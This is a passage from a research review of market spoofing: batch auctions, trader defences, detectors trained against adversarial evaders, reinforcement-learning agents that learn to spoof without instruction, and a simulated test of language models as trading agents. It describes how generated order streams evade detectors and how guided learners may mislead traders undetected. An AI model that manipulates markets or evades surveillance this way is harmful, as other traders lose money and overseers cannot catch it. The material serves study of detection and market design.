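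Matching orders in batches puts the spoofer at much greater risk. In *The Spoofing Resistance of Frequent Call Markets*, Liu, Polukarov and colleagues (2022) simulated exchanges that collect orders for ten time steps and then match them together. The spoofer gets no updates in between, so it can't withdraw its fake bids in time. In one batch market with 200 traders, about 1,457 units of the spoofer's fake orders traded per run, compared with 3 in a continuous market, and the spoofer lost heavily. When traders could choose whether to spoof, none did in equilibrium under batch matching, while 18% to 29% did under continuous trading.

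The deterrence was stronger than with cloaking, but the spoofer used a rule designed for continuous markets, and Liu and colleagues don't report testing one that adjusted the size or price of its orders to suit the batches. They also ran each game only 100 times, compared with at least 20,000 in the cloaking study.

### Ignoring one price level

Wang, Hoang and Wellman (2020), in *Learning-Based Trading Strategies in the Face of Market Manipulation*, proposed two changes to HBL that traders can adopt without waiting for an exchange to change its rules. The 2021 article gives the detailed results. The market again had 64 background traders and one exploiter, in the same three environments.

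One change is for traders to ignore all orders at a chosen price level on each side of the book when they estimate the chance of a trade. The basic spoofer always bids one tick behind the best bid, so its order is at the second-best price. A trader who ignores that level excludes the fake order, along with any genuine orders at that price.

To measure how ignoring part of the book affects payoffs, the researchers made all the HBL traders ignore one level in markets without spoofing. Ignoring the best bid and ask reduced their average payoff by 8 to 10, from around 650. Ignoring the second or third level left the average unchanged when rounded to the nearest whole number. HBL traders evidently learn most from the best prices, which helps explain why cloaking lowers payoffs substantially, since it hides those prices first.

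When a spoofer was present, traders who ignored the second level earned significantly more than those who used the full book. The exploiter earned less, and the rise in prices almost disappeared.

### Shifting the chosen price

The other change alters the price the trader submits, without changing how it reads the order book. The trader picks the price with the best expected gain, then moves it by a random amount. With an offset between −10 and 0, a buyer that chose 99,900 bids between 99,900 and 99,910, while a seller asks for up to 10 less than planned.

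Conceding a little on the price of each order was profitable even without spoofing. Standard HBL chooses each price as if the trader would never return to the market, but the trader returns about 50 times and can trade more units. A slightly higher bid trades sooner, which leaves later visits free for other trades. Offsets that made traders hold out for better prices usually reduced payoffs sharply.

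Spoofing still raised prices when traders used these offsets, but the effect wore off faster. Wang and colleagues suggest that more frequent trades gave HBL traders better evidence about prices. The gap between the best bid and ask also widened, which lowered the average fake bid from 99,972 to about 99,950.

### Profit and protection

The two remedies differ clearly in equilibrium. The table shows the background traders' surplus in the best equilibrium found for each set of strategies, again using the midpoints of the published intervals. In every case, traders could also choose ZI or standard HBL.

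| Strategies added | Spoofer? | Low shocks, high noise | Medium shocks, medium noise | High shocks, low noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 42,096 | 41,899 | 41,783 |
| None | Yes | 41,687 | 41,789 | 41,549 |
| Ignoring a level | No | 42,096 | 41,899 | 41,783 |
| Ignoring a level | Yes | 42,116 | 41,898 | 41,784 |
| Price offsets | No | 42,596 | 42,305 | 42,198 |
| Price offsets | Yes | 42,571 | 42,126 | 41,838 |
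| Both | No | 42,599 | 42,305 | 41,965 |
| Both | Yes | 42,598 | 42,321 | 41,876 |

Ignoring a price level recovered essentially all the surplus that traders lost to spoofing, but had no benefit without a spoofer. Price offsets raised surplus by 400 to 500 without a spoofer. Spoofing still reduced the surplus of traders using offsets by 179 in the medium-shock market and 360 in the high-shock market, and did them little harm only in the low-shock market. They did better than standard HBL traders because they traded more effectively in general.

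Combining the two gave most of the benefit of each. Traders who ignored the second level and also used an offset lost almost nothing to spoofing in two markets and about 89 in the third. In the high-shock market without a spoofer, however, the best equilibrium was worse than with offsets alone, because the most profitable mix of strategies was no longer stable once traders had more options.

These are the best equilibria, and traders might not reach them. In all three markets, the researchers also found equilibria in which traders could ignore a level but none did, and spoofing still did damage. In the low-shock market, surplus in those equilibria was 41,347 or 41,687, compared with 42,116 in the best one. A trader acting alone has little reason to leave such an equilibrium, so much of the benefit seems to depend on many traders changing together.

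### Could the spoofer move its orders?

If traders ignore the second-best price, a spoofer can put its fake bid elsewhere. Wang and colleagues tested this by placing the bid one tick behind the second-best or third-best bid instead of the best one. Behind the best bid, spoofing added 42, 61 and 42 to the exploiter's profit in the three markets, in the order of the table above. Behind the second-best bid, it added 11, 17 and 11, about three quarters less.

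But the traders in that test used standard HBL and read the whole book. The researchers didn't report the same test against traders who ignored a level, and in the equilibrium experiments the spoofer always stayed just behind the best bid. A trader who ignores only the second level still reads the third, so a spoofer who moved down could probably keep roughly the remaining quarter. Some of the protection in the table therefore comes from the spoofer never moving.

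How much a spoofer loses by placing its orders deeper in the book also depends on how its victims read the book. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) supports the researchers' result that deeper orders are less likely to trade by accident, but their expected effect on prices vanishes. But in the simulations of *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), fake orders did equal harm to traders who watched the book whether they were placed at depth 3, depth 8 or anywhere between, presumably because those traders responded more to the overall balance of orders than to individual prices. Against traders like that, a spoofer could move its orders down several levels without reducing the harm.

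The researchers didn't test a spoofer who places orders at several prices at once. Coscia placed his large copper orders at three different prices, so a trader who ignored one price level would still have counted the orders at the other two.

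## Detectors and manipulators that learn, 2020 to 2026

The spoofers in the Michigan group's tests of cloaking and of hardened traders followed fixed rules, but a real spoofer who knew what a surveillance program looked for would change their orders. In *Market Manipulation* (2020), Wang and Wellman modelled this contest between spoofers and detectors with neural networks trained in turn, some to detect spoofing and others to disguise it.

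### Training detectors and evaders in turn

The networks work on order streams. A stream is the sequence of orders one trader submits during a run, with each order's quantity and distance from the best quotes. The first detector learns to tell a spoofer's streams from a market maker's. A generator then learns to rewrite the spoofer's streams so that this detector classifies them as the market maker's. The next detector trains on both the original and rewritten streams, a new generator learns to evade it, and the process continues for three rounds.

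A generator could evade any detector by copying the market maker exactly, but the result would no longer manipulate anything. Its training therefore minimises the sum of two losses:

L = −Σ log(1 − D(G(x_i))) + λ · (1/N) · Σ ‖G(x_i) − x_i‖²

Here x_i is one of N original spoofing streams, G(x_i) is the rewritten version, and D is the detector's estimate of the probability that a stream is manipulative. The first term penalises detection, adding 2.30 to the loss for a rewritten stream rated at 0.9 and 0.11 for one rated at 0.1. The second term is the mean squared difference between the new stream and the original, so it penalises every change. λ sets the balance between the terms, and Wang and Wellman used λ = 1.

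The second term in the loss function is only a proxy for manipulation. The simulator measures how far the rewritten orders move the price and how much they earn, but the loss function includes neither measurement.

The researchers trained on simulated data because, they note, almost no order streams from real markets have a confirmed manipulation label. They ran 30,000 simulations and kept the 10,944 in which the spoofer made a trade in the opening stage and then moved the price at least ten ticks in its favor. Each of the kept simulations produced a group of three order streams: the spoofer's, an exploiter's that made the same kind of trades without fake orders, and the orders a market maker would have placed in the same conditions. They used 8,896 groups for training and 2,048 for testing.

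### Evasion succeeds but stops paying

Manipulation intensity is the share of the original spoofer's price effect that a rewritten stream keeps:

intensity = (P_rewritten − P_none) / (P_original − P_none)

Each P is the average trade price from the start of the manipulation stage, measured with the rewritten orders, with the original fake orders or with no fake orders. If the average is 100,000 with no fake orders, 100,040 with the original ones and 100,020 with the rewritten ones, the intensity is 0.5. The researchers set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

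Transaction risk is the number of trades a stream makes during the manipulation stage, divided by the number of times the trader arrives in that stage. The original spoofer makes no trades during this stage, so its risk is zero.

| Order streams | Payoff | Intensity | Transaction risk | Flagged by previous detector | Flagged by retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofer | 411 | 1 | 0 | – | 100% |
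| First rewrite | 362 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.59% | 100% |
| Second rewrite | 310 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0% | 100% |
| Third rewrite | 303 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0% | 100% |
| Same trades, no spoofing | 324 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Market maker | 121 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0% | 0% |

The first detector caught about 12 of the 2,048 streams in the first rewrite, and later detectors caught none of the streams written to evade them. The same detector often scored 100% on one rewrite and 0% on another, as when the one that caught every stream in the first rewrite missed every stream in the second. Retraining never produced a detector that recognised a disguise that wasn't in its training data.

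Evading detection made spoofing less profitable. Compared with the same trades without spoofing, fake orders added 87 to the original spoofer's payoff and 38 to the payoff of the first rewrite. The second and third rewrites earned 14 and 21 less than the trades without spoofing. These two losses aren't statistically significant, but the results show no sign that spoofing was still profitable.

The later versions failed because they resembled the market maker too closely. Their buying and selling were roughly balanced and their orders were mostly smaller, so they gave other traders little reason to expect a price rise. More of their orders also traded by accident. A manipulator facing the second detector would do at least as well without fake orders, so a detector can deter this kind of spoofer even if it can't detect the next version.

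The third rewrite's intensity of 0.22 probably overstates how much manipulation was left. The formula counts a move in the wrong direction as zero, so chance movements produce a positive average. Even the market maker, which isn't trying to push the price either way, scores 0.15.

The comparison also favours the original spoofer, because it includes only runs in which that spoofer moved the price by ten ticks. This selects for runs in which it was lucky, an advantage the rewritten streams did not have. Part of the fall from 1 to 0.50 may therefore be due to the selection of runs rather than the disguise.

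A bigger weakness is that the generator was trained to stay close to the original orders rather than to make money. A manipulator trained directly on profit might find a way to disguise its orders at less cost to its profit. Wang and Wellman acknowledge that a cleverer form of adaptation might remain more effective.

The detectors also learned from only one kind of honest trader, a market maker with eight price levels on each side and orders of about five units. They flagged none of its streams, but an investor who spends the day buying looks very different from a market maker. The researchers report no results for such investors, or even for their own exploiter without fake orders. Because the training and test data came from the same simulator, the perfect scores are weak evidence of how many false alarms the detectors would raise on a real exchange.

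### Manipulation that nobody programmed

Wang and Wellman started from a program written to spoof, and Gu and colleagues' learned spoofer placed its fake bid automatically. Other studies examine what a program does when its only goal is profit.

The Michigan group also studied learned manipulation of financial benchmarks, which are published figures, such as the LIBOR interest rate, that other contracts use to calculate payments. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), trades in a simulated market determine the benchmark. One trader, the manipulator, has holdings outside the market whose value depends on the benchmark. It uses either a zero-intelligence (ZI) strategy or one that a neural network learned by reinforcement learning. The background traders have no such holdings and use ZI strategies. An earlier version of the model, in *An Agent-Based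 Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, 2019), had only ZI strategies.

Both studies found that the manipulator earned less from its trades but more than made up for it on its outside holdings. The traders' combined surplus from the market fell, but their total surplus rose because it includes the manipulator's outside gains.

Suppose the manipulator holds a contract that pays 100 for each point the benchmark rises. It loses 200 by buying at poor prices, but its buying lifts the benchmark by five points, so it collects 500 on the contract. The seller of the contract loses 500, perhaps without ever trading in this market. An exchange that added up only its own traders' gains would conclude that the manipulation was beneficial.

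Manipulating a benchmark based on transactions doesn't require fake orders, because actual trades move the benchmark. A detector trained to find spoofing might therefore not flag it.

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, David Byrd trained a trading agent that was able to spoof but was not instructed to. It could buy immediately, place bids just below the market, cancel them, sell or wait, and its reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each request to the exchange. The other traders included ten that predicted prices from imbalances in the order book. The agent learned a strategy that a separately trained detector scored at 0.755 on average, where 1 means certain spoofing. With some order sizes, it earned more than Byrd's hand-written spoofer. A version that could neither place waiting bids nor cancel orders scored zero and made a small profit.

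*Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas, 2024) derived conditions under which a learning market maker will discover how to manipulate the order book. The market maker dislikes holding inventory. When it has units to sell, it can place a large buy order in one step and a sell order in the next. If sell orders fill more easily than buy orders when buyers dominate the book, and the reverse holds when sellers do, then there is some level of this dislike at which the market maker learns the sequence.

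Both conditions held in Nasdaq data for Apple, Amazon and Intel. When buyers dominated Apple's order book, a sell order at the best price had a 19.1% chance of filling within a second, compared with 11.8% for a buy order. These figures cover order books that were lopsided for any reason, whereas the proof assumes that the market maker's own large order usually tips the book and that other traders respond to it as they would to genuine demand. The data can't confirm either assumption, and they don't show that real market makers dislike inventory as much as the proof requires.

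### The problem of intent

The US ban on spoofing depends on intent, and prosecutors had the programmer's testimony to show Coscia's intent. A developer who designs a program only to make a profit leaves no such evidence. Byrd suggests that spoofing by such a program may not break the law, because recklessness is not enough under the CFTC's guidance.

A court could still infer intent if a developer notices the pattern and leaves the program running. The case is harder if nobody looked. If only deliberate spoofing is illegal, a firm has some reason not to examine what its program has learned.

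Rules on testing avoid part of this problem because a firm can break them without meaning to manipulate anyone. Cartea and colleagues point out that EU rules require firms to test trading algorithms so that they don't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets. The researchers also consider the Dodd-Frank definition too narrow, and their own covers both large orders that a trader cancels and large orders that expire.

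The spoofing ban does not cover benchmark manipulation if every order is meant to trade. Broader laws against manipulation may still apply, but each purchase looks ordinary, and the motive is to benefit holdings that an exchange may not be able to see.

### Training a trader not to spoof

Byrd also tried two ways to prevent the behaviour during training. The first reduces the learner's reward for a profitable sale as the detector's score rises. In the second, the learner scores each possible action before choosing and becomes less likely to pick those that would look like spoofing.

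| Trader | Average detector score | Its daily profit | Daily profit of order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, fixed rule | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Spoofer, fixed rule | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
| Learner without guidance | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Learner with reduced rewards | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Learner with adjusted choices | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

The last column leaves out the fastest of the order-book traders, which Byrd reports separately. Both methods greatly reduced the detector's score, and the learner kept about a third of its profit. Byrd concludes that the learner remained profitable without learning to spoof.

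The losses of the other traders make that conclusion doubtful. Those who relied on the order book lost about 50 times as much to the guided learners as to the honest trader, and more than half as much as they lost to the fixed spoofer. The detector ignores price and quantity, and uses only whether each action is an order or a cancellation and whether it is on the buy or sell side. The guided learners may have found ways to mislead other traders that the detector misses, much as Wang and Wellman's generators did, although here the developer wanted an honest trader.

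A more innocent explanation is that the learner placed large bids it was willing to have filled, and other traders misread them. The reported figures don't show which explanation is right. Byrd's experiment defines spoofing as behaviour that gets a high detector score, and he acknowledges that the guidance can prevent only behaviour the detector recognises.

### Flagging real orders

All these detectors learned from simulated manipulators. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Timothée Fabre and Damien Challet instead used real orders from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. They did not need confirmed cases of spoofing because they asked whether each order could have made spoofing profitable.

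Their neural network predicts the distribution of price moves over the next second, with and without a given buy order in the book. They use these predictions to calculate whether someone trying to sell $100 of the currency would expect to gain from the order's presence, after allowing for the chance that the order trades. If so, they flag the order as suspicious. They test sell orders the same way, with buying and selling reversed.

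Over four days in December (the paper gives the year as both 2022 and 2024), the method flagged about 31% of 8.6 million large orders. This share doesn't measure how much spoofing took place, because an honest order can also move the price in a direction that would have suited a spoofer. The data don't identify traders, so nobody can check whether the trader who placed an order was also trading on the other side.

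To support the method, Fabre and Challet note that flagged orders often arrived in bursts of similar, round sizes, and that prices then moved further in the direction the orders implied. The bursts are some evidence for the method, though market makers also place several orders at once. The price moves are weaker evidence, because the method selects orders partly by their predicted effect on the price.

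They also found that almost none of the flagged orders were at the best price, and inferred that spoofers rarely place orders there. But the calculation includes the cost of a fake order being filled, which is highest at the best price, so it would rarely flag an order there, whoever placed it. At best, the method can shorten the list of orders for an investigator who can see traders' identities.

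### Language models as traders

By late 2026, brokers had begun letting AI agents place orders for customers. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, put two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, into a simulated market for 1,680 sessions. The models either bought a set quantity or acted as market makers, deciding once a minute for twelve minutes. Some sessions had limits that blocked certain orders before they reached the market.

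All of the alerts came from market making, and every one was for a self-match, in which a model's new order traded with its own earlier one. None was for spoofing. Without limits or any reminder about conduct, Sonnet self-matched in 10 of 30 sessions. A one-sentence reminder reduced that to 2 of 30. Haiku self-matched in 3 of 240 sessions without limits.

This is weak evidence that language models won't spoof for profit. Byrd's learner had ten simulated days of trial and error to discover that spoofing was profitable, while these models made twelve decisions and weren't trained on the results. Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds when the researchers asked it to design a spoofing strategy that would evade the alerts, but they tried only one prompt.

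The limits rejected any order that would cause a self-match, so the absence of alerts doesn't show whether the models had become more careful. The limits also reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15%. Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke a limit on the number of price levels it could use. Only 9 broke the cap on total order size, so the limit that most restricts large fake orders accounted for little of the disruption.

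Nandi and colleagues then used a search program to look for spoofing schedules that their hand-written alert rules would miss. They ran 24 searches under different limits and assumptions about how prices respond, and tested each resulting schedule in 100 new sessions. They also tried two other detectors. One used the ratio of orders and cancellations to trades, a measure similar to the one the Oslo exchange bases its fee on. The other was a simple statistical model trained on seven features of each session.

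| Detector | Spoofing sessions flagged | Large market maker's sessions flagged | Other honest sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0 of 2,400 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Order-to-trade ratio | 1,816 of 2,400 | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 |
| Learned detector | 2,400 of 2,400 | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 |

The learned detector's perfect score has the same weakness as the 100% scores in 2020. The detector had trained on random schedules from the same family that the search program drew on, and the program had searched for schedules that evaded the hand-written rules, not the learned detector. In a harder test, a new search looked for schedules that evaded all three detectors and found none. But the learned detector relied most on a feature that every schedule in the family shared and honest traders mostly lacked, so the search could not remove it. Wang and Wellman's generators could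 change a stream much more freely, and their output evaded every detector it was tested against.

The false alerts matter more for an exchange. The learned detector flagged 3% of all honest sessions, all of them from the large market maker, which supplies much of the liquidity other traders depend on. If one session in a hundred were manipulative and the rest looked like that market maker's, the detector would raise about 15 false alerts for each correct one.
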